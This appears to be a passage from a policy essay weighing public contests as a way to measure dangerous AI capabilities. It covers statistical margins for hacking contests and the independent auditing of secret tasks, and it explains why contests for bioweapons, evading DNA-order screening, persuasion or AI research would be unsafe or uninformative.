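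Quarterly editions would be good at catching sudden jumps but poor at measuring ordinary growth. If each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.7 units of ability on the Rasch scale, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months means growth of about 0.45 units a quarter. With 60 tasks in each edition, the margin of error for the change in a system's lead over the reference would be about 1.1 units, more than twice the growth. Over a year, growth would be about 1.8 units, and combining four editions would cut the margin of error to about 0.55, so organisers could measure year-to-year change fairly well. Anchors would narrow the margin further, because old and new systems would attempt the same tasks. The organisers should publish these margins with every result, or reporters will treat random quarterly changes as news.

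Liu's complaint about the American framework also suggests that the people who write the tasks should not be the only ones who check the results. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another of the centres Liu names, could audit the secret tasks and the logs. Liu argues that such centres are independent because they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. With an audit, the public still could not see the anchors but would have to take less on trust.

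A standing public contest seems worth trying if its prizes are modest and the release of code is delayed. It would cost little compared with AIxCC and, unlike the classified process, would produce a public record that people can compare from year to year. An institute with early access will usually test a new model sooner, so the contest should add to standing tests, not replace them.

### Dangerous skills other than hacking

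Hacking suits contests unusually well because it has three properties that few other dangerous skills combine. A program can check immediately whether an entrant has found the flag. The organisers can host the attack on a network that they erase afterwards. If an entrant finds a real flaw, the software's maintainers can repair it.

A public contest in making biological weapons would itself be dangerous. Someone would have to build and test a design in a laboratory to check whether it worked. The winning entry would be a recipe for a weapon, and nobody could release a fix that protects everyone from it. Prizes would also encourage more people to learn to make such weapons.

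A public contest could be unsafe even if software checked the entries automatically. The AI Action Plan calls for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. A contest to get dangerous orders past this screening would be easy to run, because software could instantly report whether an order went through. But each successful entry would be a way to buy dangerous DNA, and it might keep working until every company had updated its screening. A small number of vetted people should do this testing instead and report privately to the companies.

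Private testing in biology has not produced clear answers either. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons. A public contest would be a poor way to resolve that uncertainty because the most informative tasks would also be the most dangerous.

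A contest can test a harmless related skill, but safer substitute tasks usually reveal less about the dangerous one. For example, scores in CASP, the protein structure contest, show that AI has become very good at one part of biology. They are little evidence of whether a beginner with an AI model could grow a dangerous virus, which also takes materials and practical laboratory skill.

A computer cannot check whether someone has truly changed their mind, so organisers of a persuasion contest would need many volunteers and would have to question them again weeks later to see whether the effect had lasted. Choosing unimportant topics would keep the contest fairly safe, but people may be much harder to persuade on the political and personal beliefs that a manipulator would target.

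AI research resembles hacking in that a computer can often check whether a new training method beats an old one. The danger of an AI research contest is that it would speed up AI development, because any developer who read about a winning training method could use it, whereas an exploit for a planted flaw is useless once the contest ends. Organisers could keep the winning methods secret, but they would still be paying people to find ways to speed up AI and trusting the winners not to use them.
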